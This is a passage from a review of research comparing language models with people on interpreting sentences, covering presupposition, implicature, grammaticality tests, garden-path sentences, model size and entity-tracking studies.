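The experiment also tested whether accepting one empty case makes the next one easier to accept. In some earlier trials, the only matching picture showed an empty case, so participants had to consider it. This made people more likely to accept an empty case afterwards. It made no reliable difference to GPT-5 nano and made Gemma and Llama 4 Scout less likely to accept one. Tanaka and colleagues therefore doubt that any of these models has the human bias, although Llama 4 Scout matched the human rate of answers.

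The evidence from Gemma is weaker than from the other two. The researchers discarded 192 of its 320 runs because it made too many mistakes on simple filler items, and three smaller Gemma models failed those items in every run.

### Presuppositions that models accept too readily

Anyone who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. But "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may presuppose that John has a wetsuit, or only that he has one if he is a scuba diver.

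One theory is that listeners compare how likely the presupposition is given their background knowledge with how likely it is once they also suppose the "if" clause is true. If the clause makes the presupposition much more likely, as being a diver does for owning a wetsuit, listeners assume the presupposition only on condition that the clause is true. If the clause makes little difference, as when it mentions someone's flight and the presupposition is that they have a sister, listeners assume the presupposition outright.

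*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 sentences, 120 people and four models. The people and models rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 7. Some sentences had an "if" clause relevant to the presupposition, and others had an irrelevant one, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". In one condition, each sentence followed a short description of the person it was about, such as where they came from.

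People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, especially if the possession was also uncommon. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the presupposition as very likely on average in every condition, with averages between 6.43 and 6.93. GPT-5's averages ranged from 5.43 to 6.53 and were highest for irrelevant clauses. It gave both the diver's wetsuit and the coffee drinker's wetsuit a 6. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranked the sentences most like people did, with correlations of 0.25 without the descriptions and 0.38 with them. GPT-5's ratings did not reliably correlate with people's.

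The theory predicts that listeners will assume the presupposition outright when the "if" clause is irrelevant, so ratings should be higher for Sara than for the diver. GPT-5's average wetsuit ratings fit that prediction better than people's do, although Azin and colleagues regard GPT-5's ratings as a failure to consider relevance. People may have been rating how likely a coffee drinker is to own a wetsuit rather than what a reliable speaker had taken for granted. GPT-5 and Gemini drew the inference more widely than people did, but it isn't clear that they were wrong.

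It is clearly wrong to accept a false presupposition. The right reply to "How old is the current king of France?" is that France has no king. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares models as speakers, which produce a suitable reply, with models as listeners, which judge a reply. The tests of false presuppositions use German prompts on political topics, and the listeners classify each reply as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or unclear.

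A second task, also in German, was about choosing the right word. "A sun" is odd because "the sun" was available and presupposes more, namely that there is just one. Speakers had to choose between "the" and "a", or "both" and "all", while listeners judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 14 models:

| Task | Model | As listener | As speaker |
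|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions, "False Scenarios" set | Mistral 7B | 33 | 2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 16 |
| | GPT-4o | 78 | 84 |
| False presuppositions, "False Claims" set | Mistral 7B | 38 | 10 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 21 |
| | GPT-4o | 63 | 38 |
| Choosing the right word | GPT-4o | 92 | 67 |
| | GPT-5 | 86 | 100 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 |

As speakers, the two small models almost never rejected the false presupposition, and GPT-4o failed to reject it for most of the "False Claims". Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are better listeners than speakers. For false presuppositions, the comparison is uneven because a listener can be right about a third of the time by guessing among three labels, while a speaker has to challenge the question without any prompting. Mistral, as a listener, was right only about a third of the time on the "False Scenarios".

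The word-choice task compares speakers and listeners more fairly, since both roles had two options. As speakers, many of the weaker models chose "a" where the context required "the", but as listeners they made the inference and recognised the same mistake in a finished sentence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as speakers, so the advantage for listeners doesn't hold for the strongest models tested.

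A third task tested logical deduction. GPT-5 was right every time in both roles, while Claude scored 5% as the listener, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format.

### Withdrawing an inference

A conversation may give a listener reason to draw an inference and then reason to drop it. In an example from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), Bo asks whether Aya needs help with anything. Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels the suggestion by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now".

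The researchers define both steps in terms of probability. Let b be the implied belief, c the context, u the first remark and u× the one that cancels it. G is the probability that the people in the conversation would give to a belief:

- Drawing the implicature: G(b | c, u) > G(¬b | c, u)
- Recognising the cancellation: G(b | c, u, u×) < G(b | c, u)

They collected 271 items and asked 90 people to rate how likely each implied belief was, with or without the cancelling remark. For models, they estimated G from answers to a true-or-false question. The table compares people with the best model for each kind of item:

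| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing "not all" from "some" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B, among others) |
| Drawing implied causes in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Drawing implicatures in short written dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Drawing implicatures in real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Recognising cancellations in telephone conversations | 92% | 84% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |
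| Both steps, written dialogues | 90% | 76% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |
| Both steps, telephone conversations | 72% | 40% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |

The perfect scores for "some" are misleading. Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen2.5 also scored 100% when the researchers removed the sentence with "some" and asked only whether the "not all" statement was true. Few things are true of all places or all people, so a model can accept such statements without inferring anything from "some".

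On telephone conversations, the models' main problem was failing to draw the implicature. Qwen3 recognised 84% of the cancellations, but it both drew the implicature and recognised its cancellation for only 40% of the items. Models also sometimes failed to withdraw an inference even when the second remark explicitly denied it, though explicit denials raised their scores.

GPT-5.4 kept its answer in 96% of cases when the second remark was irrelevant. Its confidence fell after only 32% of the cancelling remarks and rose after only 32% of the supporting ones. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

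The measure may be too coarse to show this for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models did not provide probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "true" all ten times, a supporting remark could not raise the count, and a cancelling remark that made "true" slightly less likely might not lower it. For open models, however, even a tiny fall in probability counted as recognising a cancellation.

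### Is a literal answer an error?

A literal answer is easiest to call wrong when nearly everyone draws the inference, as people did in the lawn example. But only 57% of people's answers about biscuit conditionals matched the expected one, and an earlier study by Evcen and Barner found 58%. People also accepted the empty case about half the time. A model that always takes such sentences literally differs from people as a group, though many people would give the same answer to any one sentence.

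People's answers about "some" also vary with time pressure and age. "Some elephants are mammals" is literally true but misleading, because it implies that not all elephants are. Adults who reject the sentence take longer to answer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure. This suggests that the inference takes extra effort, though other experiments have found evidence against this. Children accept such sentences more often than adults do.

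The wording of the question also matters. *Neither True nor False* (2026) asked models to judge sentences as true, false or neither. Without examples or instructions to reason, no model rejected a sentence with "some" that was literally true. A person asked strictly about truth could reasonably do the same.

Cho found that the testing method could reverse a model's apparent preference. Small Qwen2 models from 2024 were given "The movie is good" and asked to choose between two conclusions, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". They often scored close to 100%. When Cho compared the probabilities of the two sentences instead, the same models rarely gave the first a higher probability. That comparison puts the first sentence at a disadvantage because it contains an extra word.

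Kou and colleagues asked models whether they would conclude from "Some teenagers criticize Guy" that the speaker believes not all teenagers do. This question leaves more room for implicature. They also tested the inference from "or" to "not both", and varied how long models reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning made 30 of 40 open models significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both, and made four less literal. GPT-5 drew the "not all" inference 20.6 percentage points less often with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 depended on the format of the question.

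The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 inferred "not all" for 38.8% of items when it answered at once, 52.0% when the researchers interrupted its reasoning after 128 tokens and asked for an answer, and 1.1% when it finished reasoning. It often favoured the inference and then rejected it because the words didn't strictly require it. But more reasoning improved its interpretation of indirect answers like the one about gloves, where the literal meaning alone gives no answer.

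Literal answers to Kou's question are not necessarily errors, because "some" allows both readings and the study did not test ordinary people on the same items. A better test is whether a model's answers change with how much the speaker has checked. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. In the scenarios they saw, a panel of annotators always judged "some" misleading when the speaker had checked every object and acceptable when the speaker had not, so a model that treats the two cases alike is making a mistake.

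Whether the speaker had checked everything made little difference to most models' interpretations. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 inferred "not all" only 4.2 percentage points more often when the speaker had checked everything. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the increase was 84.0 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort.

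## Whether models trail humans, and whether size closes the gap

A model that takes "Some students passed" literally may be logically right and still answer differently from most people. Whether it lags behind people therefore depends on what the comparison measures. A claim that models lag can refer to any of three things:

- Accuracy: the model gives the ideal answer less often than people do.
- Agreement: the model's answers differ from those people actually give, including their mistakes and disagreements.
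- Consistency: the model changes its answer more often than people do when a question comes up again in the same or equivalent words.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) call a model "human-level" if it matches people's accuracy and "human-like" if it also resembles them in its errors and uncertainty. The invented figures below show how a model can be one without the other. Suppose one text says only that Mary deceived Alice, another says only that Mary kissed Alice, and the question each time is whether Alice did the same to Mary. The ideal answer to both questions is "no", but people know that kisses are often returned.

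| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to "Was Mary deceived?" | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| "No" to "Was Mary kissed?" | 55% | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Average difference from people | – | 25 points | 5 points |

Model A is more accurate than people but agrees with them much less than model B does. A model's agreement with people can also conflict with its consistency. If 55% of people always answer "no" about the kiss and 45% always answer "yes", each person is consistent, but a single model can match the split only by changing its answer.

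The official answer to a test item may not be the one people would give. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine published tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. A model with a perfect score on that test would disagree with people more than half the time.

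### Forty questions about who did what to whom

The main dispute over whether models trail people concerns a set of 40 comprehension questions from *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024). In one item, the text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The texts name three or five people and contain no pronouns or negation, so the reader mainly has to work out who did what to whom, which depends largely on syntax. If models failed here, their problems would extend beyond the parts of interpretation that syntax leaves open.

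The researchers tested seven chatbots between December 2023 and February 2024: ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 180 billion, Mixtral, Bard and Gemini. Each model answered every question three times in one word and three times at any length. The researchers also tested 400 people, who each answered half of the questions three times.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, and Falcon and Llama 2 66%, compared with about 90% for people. The models were also less consistent than people, whose answers hardly ever changed. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times for 83% of items. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

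Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, reply that the study overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same questions to 120 people. Half saw each text together with its question, as in the original study, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The table compares their scores with those of models. The GPT-4 and Falcon scores are for one-word answers and come from an earlier version of the reply, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

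| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, original study | about 90% |
| People, text and question together | 85.2% |
| People, question after the text | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues consider 73% the fairer figure because people normally hear or read a sentence once, and reread mainly when they didn't understand it. This is reasonable if the claim is about everyday comprehension. But a language model has access to the whole text while it answers, as they acknowledge, so the closest human equivalent is someone with the text in front of them. People in that position still beat all seven of the original models.

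The new participants also scored about five points lower than the original ones under similar conditions. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy control questions, which they say the original study counted towards its scores. Dentella and colleagues say they left those questions out. Even if they were counted, the control questions made up only 5% of the total, so including them would raise 85.2% to about 86% at most, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

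Rakshit and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 in December 2025, and both answered every question correctly. Dentella and colleagues had posted the questions online, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. Even so, the original study is no longer evidence that the best models trail people on such questions.

### Objections to the questions and the scoring

In 40% of the items, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. For example, one text ends "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary", and the expected answer to whether Mary was kissed is "no". People made more mistakes on these items than on the others in both the original study and the new one. So did Bard and Gemini, the two least accurate models. This is good evidence that some of the models' errors are like people's, and Dentella and colleagues themselves note that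 some readers may understand "kiss" as mutual.

The expected "no" also depends on a pragmatic assumption. The text never states that nobody kissed Mary, so readers who answer "no" are assuming that it mentions every relevant kiss, an inference much like the step from "some" to "not all". Half of the 40 questions have "no" as the expected answer, so the test counts one kind of pragmatic inference as correct and another as an error.

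Rakshit and colleagues also had new participants judge the models' 840 longer answers, with at least five people for each answer. They counted an original score as wrong if at least 80% of these judges disagreed with it. By this standard, Dentella and colleagues had mistakenly marked 191 answers as wrong and 54 as right. For example, they had marked Falcon wrong for saying that Andrew was laughed at, although the text said that Molly laughed at him. The corrections would raise the models' overall accuracy on longer answers by about 16 percentage points and leave the one-word scores unchanged. But at least 80% of the judges agreed with each other on only about three-fifths of the longer answers, so the corrected scores are uncertain too.

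The objection to the consistency results is weaker. Rakshit and colleagues point out that a chatbot may treat a repeated question as a hint that its previous answer was wrong, whereas people in an online experiment know that the repetition is automatic. This could explain some of the changed answers, but they did not test it. Another cause may be temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, so it will usually repeat its answer whether or not it has understood the question. Rakshit and colleagues used this setting in their own tests, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of consistency. A better test would change the wording but keep the meaning, for example by asking "Did Mary deceive Lucy?" and then "Was Lucy deceived by Mary?"

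### What prompts miss and what probabilities add

When Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no" after each question, the correct answer had the higher probability on all 40 items. In the original study, only 66% of the answers the model gave were right. A general preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain the perfect score, because each was correct for half of the items.

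Hu and Levy found similar gaps in 2023, when they compared probabilities with metalinguistic prompts for three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. In the simplest task, one prompt asked "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" and then gave the beginning of the sentence. A model that handled this prompt perfectly would give the next word the same probability with or without the question, but the models often gave it different probabilities.

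With few exceptions, reading off the probabilities worked at least as well as the best prompt. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from continuing a text. Models that performed above chance did better when a prompt showed both sentences of a minimal pair than when it asked about each separately. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge in question. All six models are now old, so the size of the gap in current chatbots is unknown.

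Probabilities have the opposite problem, because they can reflect word frequency and sentence length as well as knowledge of language. This problem was central to another dispute, about grammar. For *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models in late 2022 and early 2023 whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. Only half of the sentences were, but the models answered "yes" 75% of the time and were right 57% of the time.

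Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar. In nearly all pairs, the two older models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, which people also got wrong more often than not. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, assessed the sentences individually. Even the best possible surprisal cut-off separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only 58% to 60% of the time.

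The two results are compatible. A single cut-off does not adjust for sentence length or word frequency, while comparing the two sentences in a pair removes most of their effect. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a sentence on its own, so passing the paired test does not necessarily show that a model can do the same task as people.

Hu and colleagues also gave models the exact instructions that people had received, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people. The instructions were to reply with the letter C if a sentence was correct. Leivada and colleagues object to the scoring because it counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply.

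Some of the official answers were debatable too. One test sentence was "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves", which the researchers classed as ungrammatical because "themselves" doesn't match "foreman". Hu and colleagues found that one group of people followed the official answers on sentences like this, while another accepted all of the sentences, as one would expect of speakers who use "themselves" for a single person. A model that accepts the foreman sentence is marked wrong, even though many people accept it too.

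*Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), a later study of four of the same constructions, found that GPT-4 was more accurate than people but less consistent. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time in September 2023, compared with 76% for people, and its entire advantage came from grammatical sentences. When a sentence was repeated, GPT-4 changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people.

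### BLiMP and the limits of testing form

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test that predates today's chatbots, compared models with people on 12 areas of English grammar. It uses 67 generated sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability. People saw both sentences and chose the more acceptable one.

| Area | GPT-2 | People |
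|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Agreement of words like "herself" | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Binding | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Ellipsis | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Quantifiers | 71.3% | 86.6% |

GPT-2, the best of the four models tested, scored about 7 points below individual people overall (the paper's text says 8). When 20 people judged the same type of pair, the majority's choice matched the official answer 96.4% of the time, which is 15 points above GPT-2.

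GPT-2's good score for ellipsis is not evidence that it could recover omitted words. In a typical pair, the acceptable sentence is "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few". In the unacceptable one, "important" has moved to the end, after "a few". A model can choose correctly just by detecting that "a few important" is a poor ending, without working out what Stacey cleans or whether her books are important too. Warstadt and colleagues wanted both sentences in a pair to be the same length, which ruled out most kinds of ellipsis because omitting words makes a sentence shorter.

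BLiMP's quantifier items test, for example, whether a model prefers "No boy knew fewer than six guys" to "No boy knew at most six guys". They don't test which quantifier takes scope over the other. The binding items test where words like "himself" can appear, since a string of words alone can't show whom "him" refers to. BLiMP therefore measures grammar rather than interpretation, and GPT-2's results were uneven even on grammar.

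### Sentences that mislead people

If models had difficulty only with context and pragmatics, they should cope well with sentences that are hard because of their structure. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2026), in *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, tested this with 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four were garden-path sentences, in which the first words suggest a structure that turns out to be wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to take "the deer" as what the man hunted and then have to revise that when they reach "ran". The other three kinds were:

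- Nested clauses, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat".
- Sentences with two similar nouns, such as "banker" and "barber", that readers may confuse.
- Sentences with several negative elements, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Taken literally, this means that people can ignore every head injury, but most readers take it to mean the opposite.

GPT-5 was right 93.7% of the time on these last three kinds and 46.8% of the time on garden paths, while people scored 32.4% and 25.8%. Amouyal and colleagues explain that people saw the sentences one word at a time and had five seconds to answer, so, like the participants who scored 73% on Dentella's questions, they could not reread. At least under these conditions, GPT-5 was more accurate than people on both groups of sentences, though its score was closer to theirs on garden paths.

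The 46.8% figure also comes from GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. At high effort, its scores on the four kinds of garden path rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, to an average of about 88%. Difficult sentence structures still cause errors in a strong model that answers quickly, but GPT-5 avoided most of them with more reasoning.

The question about the deer also depends on more than syntax. The expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "no", because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. People got only 13.3% of such questions right, and still only 19.1% when the sentence had the easier order "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", so most of their errors had little to do with the garden path. They probably inferred that a man hunting near a deer was hunting that deer, which is sensible even though the grammar doesn't require it.

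Larger models were not reliably more accurate on any of the seven structures. The 11-billion-parameter Llama beat the 90-billion-parameter one overall, by 59.6% to 49.4%. But when Amouyal and colleagues ranked the structures by difficulty for people and for each model, the larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is unknown, had the highest correlation with the human ranking, at 0.93, where 1 means an identical order.

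They also compared each difficult sentence with an easier version. People do worse on the difficult one, and so do models of middling ability. The weakest models do badly on both versions and the strongest do well on both, so a model can become less like people in this respect as it improves.

Reading times show a similar pattern. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts words as people do should assign lower probability to words they read more slowly. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting words also fitted reading times more closely. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that this trend has since reversed because models now predict words much better than people can. For example, a model may easily predict "Tupelo" in a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, while many readers do not know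 he was born there.

### The effect of size on each phenomenon

The table collects the evidence on model size for the phenomena in this and earlier sections. Few of the studies isolate the effect of size, because larger models are often also newer and trained on more data.

| Phenomenon | Models | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns after simple negation | GPT-2 and GPT-3, tested in 2022 | More accurate when the context has two nouns |
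| Pronouns after double negation (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, tested in 2025 | The 8-billion-parameter models scored lower than the 3-billion one |
| Choosing between antecedents | 20 models, tested in 2024 | Size not isolated; newer models were not always more human-like |
| Ellipsis (Hwang) | Ten recent models, 2026 | Better at judging grammaticality, no better at interpretation |
| Preferred scope reading (Kamath and colleagues) | Llama 2, tested in 2024 | Accuracy rose from 58% to 88% |
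| "Few" (Michaelov and Bergen) | 22 models from 2022 or earlier | Less accurate, but slightly more accurate on Gupta's version of the test |
| Implicature and presupposition | Various models, 2024 to 2026 | No controlled comparison of sizes |
| Judging grammaticality | Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested in 2023 | GPT-4 was the most accurate; the other two were about equal |
| Garden paths and other hard structures | 31 models, including GPT-5 | No clear trend in accuracy; order of difficulty closer to people's |
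| Reading times | Many models, mostly smaller than current chatbots | Closer to people at first, then further away |

The effect of model size on interpretation varies. Larger models show the clearest gain in choosing the preferred scope reading. Hwang's results best support the idea that size improves grammar more than interpretation, though they come from metalinguistic questions.

Both cases in which larger models became less accurate are doubtful. Gupta's reanalysis explains most of the drop in accuracy for "few", and the result for double negation comes from comparing only a few small models from different releases. The decline in how well models predict reading times is better established. It is a decline in agreement with people, and it happened because the models became better at predicting text.

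Size also affects whether reasoning helps a model. In Amouyal's tests, allowing Qwen3 to reason before answering lowered the average score of the 0.6-billion-parameter version by 25.7 percentage points and raised that of the 32-billion-parameter version by 17.9. Comparing models without letting them reason first can therefore understate the advantage of larger models. But more reasoning does not help with every kind of interpretation, as the results on ellipsis and "some" showed.

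## Explanations of the remaining errors

Larger models and longer reasoning have removed some errors of interpretation and left others. According to step 3 of the argument about models, the remaining errors come from training, because text gives models an incomplete or unreliable knowledge of discourse and pragmatics. There are at least six explanations of how that might happen, and they have different consequences. For example, more text should help if models see too few examples of a construction, but no amount will be enough if text lacks something essential.

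### Missing intentions

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the most radical explanation in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the words people use and what they intend to communicate, and argue that a model can't learn this relation from text alone because text contains only the words. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across coconuts or anything else the words refer to, so it has no basis for useful advice.

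If this is why models make mistakes, the mistakes should be worst where the answer depends on what a speaker knows or wants, and more text should not remove them. Kou and colleagues' study of "some" partly fits this prediction. Most of the models tested hardly distinguished speakers who had checked everything from speakers who had not, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b clearly did.

The linguist Christopher Potts and others have replied that understanding a language may be a matter of having the right dispositions to use it. On this view, someone who uses "every" and "few" as other speakers do, and responds to them appropriately, understands them. Text contains plenty of evidence about how people use words. It also contains evidence about their intentions, because people explain what they meant and correct those who misunderstood them.

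The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Someone who defines meaning partly in terms of intentions can deny that a model understands language even if it never makes a mistake. But a lack of understanding in that sense does not predict which mistakes a model will make.

### A missing record

A more specific explanation is that models keep no reliable record of the discourse. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a record as an empirical reply to Bender and Koller. Suppose a chest contains only a key and someone takes the key. Even if the story never mentions that the chest is now empty, it can't sensibly continue with someone taking an apple out of it. Representing the state of the chest would therefore help a model predict the text.

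The researchers gave two early models, BART and T5, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict what each beaker contained. The probe was right for roughly 75% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for always guessing that the contents had not changed.

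Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that almost all of this success came from easy cases. In 62.7% of cases the beaker's contents had not changed, and in another 24.9% the beaker had become empty, which a word like "drain" indicates. The probe was right about 86.8% of these easy cases but only 3.1% of the rest.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used the information. They took two texts, each ending with the draining of a different beaker, and copied the internal numbers for the beaker drained in the second text into the model's representation of the first. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. This is good evidence that the information affects what the model writes, but draining is one of the easy cases.

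Kim and Schuster designed a task with fewer shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains …". An invented example with three boxes shows what it has to work out:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | coin | key | ring, pen |
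| "Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 2" | empty | key, coin | ring, pen |
| "Remove the pen from Box 3" | empty | key, coin | ring |
| "Put the stamp into Box 2" | empty | key, coin, stamp | ring |

The correct answer for Box 2 is the key, the coin and the stamp. A model that ignores the operations will give only the initial contents, "the key". The original GPT-3 and two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly made this kind of mistake. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did better and was still right more than 25% of the time when seven operations had affected the same box.

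The three GPT-3.5 models in the study, which were trained on a large amount of program code, all did better than the GPT-3 models, which were trained mainly on text. Kim and Schuster suggest that training on code encourages tracking more strongly than training on text, because a program works only if its author has kept track of its variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) extended the test to open models. The smallest model that tracked the boxes reliably had 7 billion parameters and had been trained very extensively on code.

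Much smaller models can follow short stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models on stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. The models assigned probabilities to two continuations, only one of which took the object from its current place. Pythia with 410 million parameters did about as well as people. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 89.6%, compared with 79.3% for people, who had 40 seconds to read each story.

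The result for the smallest models needs some caution, because in several of the printed examples the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentions. A model could reject it without tracking anything. But Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were also close to perfect when they had to name the location themselves, a version on which people were right 75.3% of the time. The stories were short, however, and the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, the other small family in the study, included some code.

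### How transformers track changes

A model can answer such questions without keeping a running record. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined three models on the boxes task, mainly the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Just before the model answered, probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question asked about (chance was about 50%). They identified which of the seven boxes an object was in less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). The model apparently gathers the relevant facts once it is clear which box the question is about.

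When a text said to remove an object, CodeLlama became less likely to name that object, whichever box the question was about. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that it would make mistakes when two boxes contained objects with the same name. For example, Box 0 and Box 3 might each contain a pill, and the text might say to remove the pill from Box 0. CodeLlama wrongly omitted the pill from Box 3's contents in 56% of such cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so in 27%. The models were treating two pills as one, much as Zhu and Frank suspected that earlier models did with two dogs.

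In another test, the instruction was to remove a hat from Box 0, although the hat was in Box 3. In 84% of cases, CodeLlama then answered as if the hat was no longer in Box 3. The researchers count this as an error, but a person might reasonably think the speaker got the box number wrong and meant the hat in Box 3.

Doing without a running record need not cause errors. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They found no sign that the networks calculated the order one step at a time. Instead, the networks combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs:

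a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each round doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so eight of them take only three rounds. Some networks first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used pairing to choose among the rest. That method was harder to carry out reliably.

These networks were trained specifically for the task. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented rearrangements as program code that only occasionally reported the current order. Transformers still failed, while some recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read, did very well. The lack of a running record of the current state is therefore a plausible cause of errors in texts with many changes, but a less plausible one in a two-sentence text about a farmer and a cow.

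### Unused information

A model might also contain the right information but fail to use it. Davis and van Schijndel's networks seemed to do this with the word "who". If this explanation is right, probes should detect the correct interpretation even when the model's answer is wrong, and strengthening that signal should correct the answer.

Tang and colleagues found a clear example of unused information in CodeLlama. Probes at the box number could detect that an object had been removed from that particular box, which is exactly the information required for a correct answer. Erasing this signal did not change the model's answers, but erasing the cruder signal at the object's name did, so the model used the cruder signal.

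The researchers also erased the crude signal in cases where it had caused a mistake. In the tests with the pills and the hat, the missing object then reappeared in the answer 59% to 74% of the time. This suggests that the model had the correct answer all along, but erasing the signal may just have made it ignore the instruction to remove something, which would also produce the correct answer in these tests. When the text described removing an object and then putting it into a different box, so that the order of the operations mattered, erasing the signal corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's mistakes.

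Probes also need care, as the easy beakers showed, because a probe can succeed without the model having tracked anything.

### Rare constructions

Double negations and gapped sentences are rare in ordinary writing, so models may have seen too few examples. If so, errors should be most common in the rarest constructions, and a little targeted training should reduce them. The results on ellipsis fit both predictions. Hwang's models did worst on less frequent constructions such as gapping and sluicing, and a few hundred extra examples improved all of Zhang and Bos's parsers.

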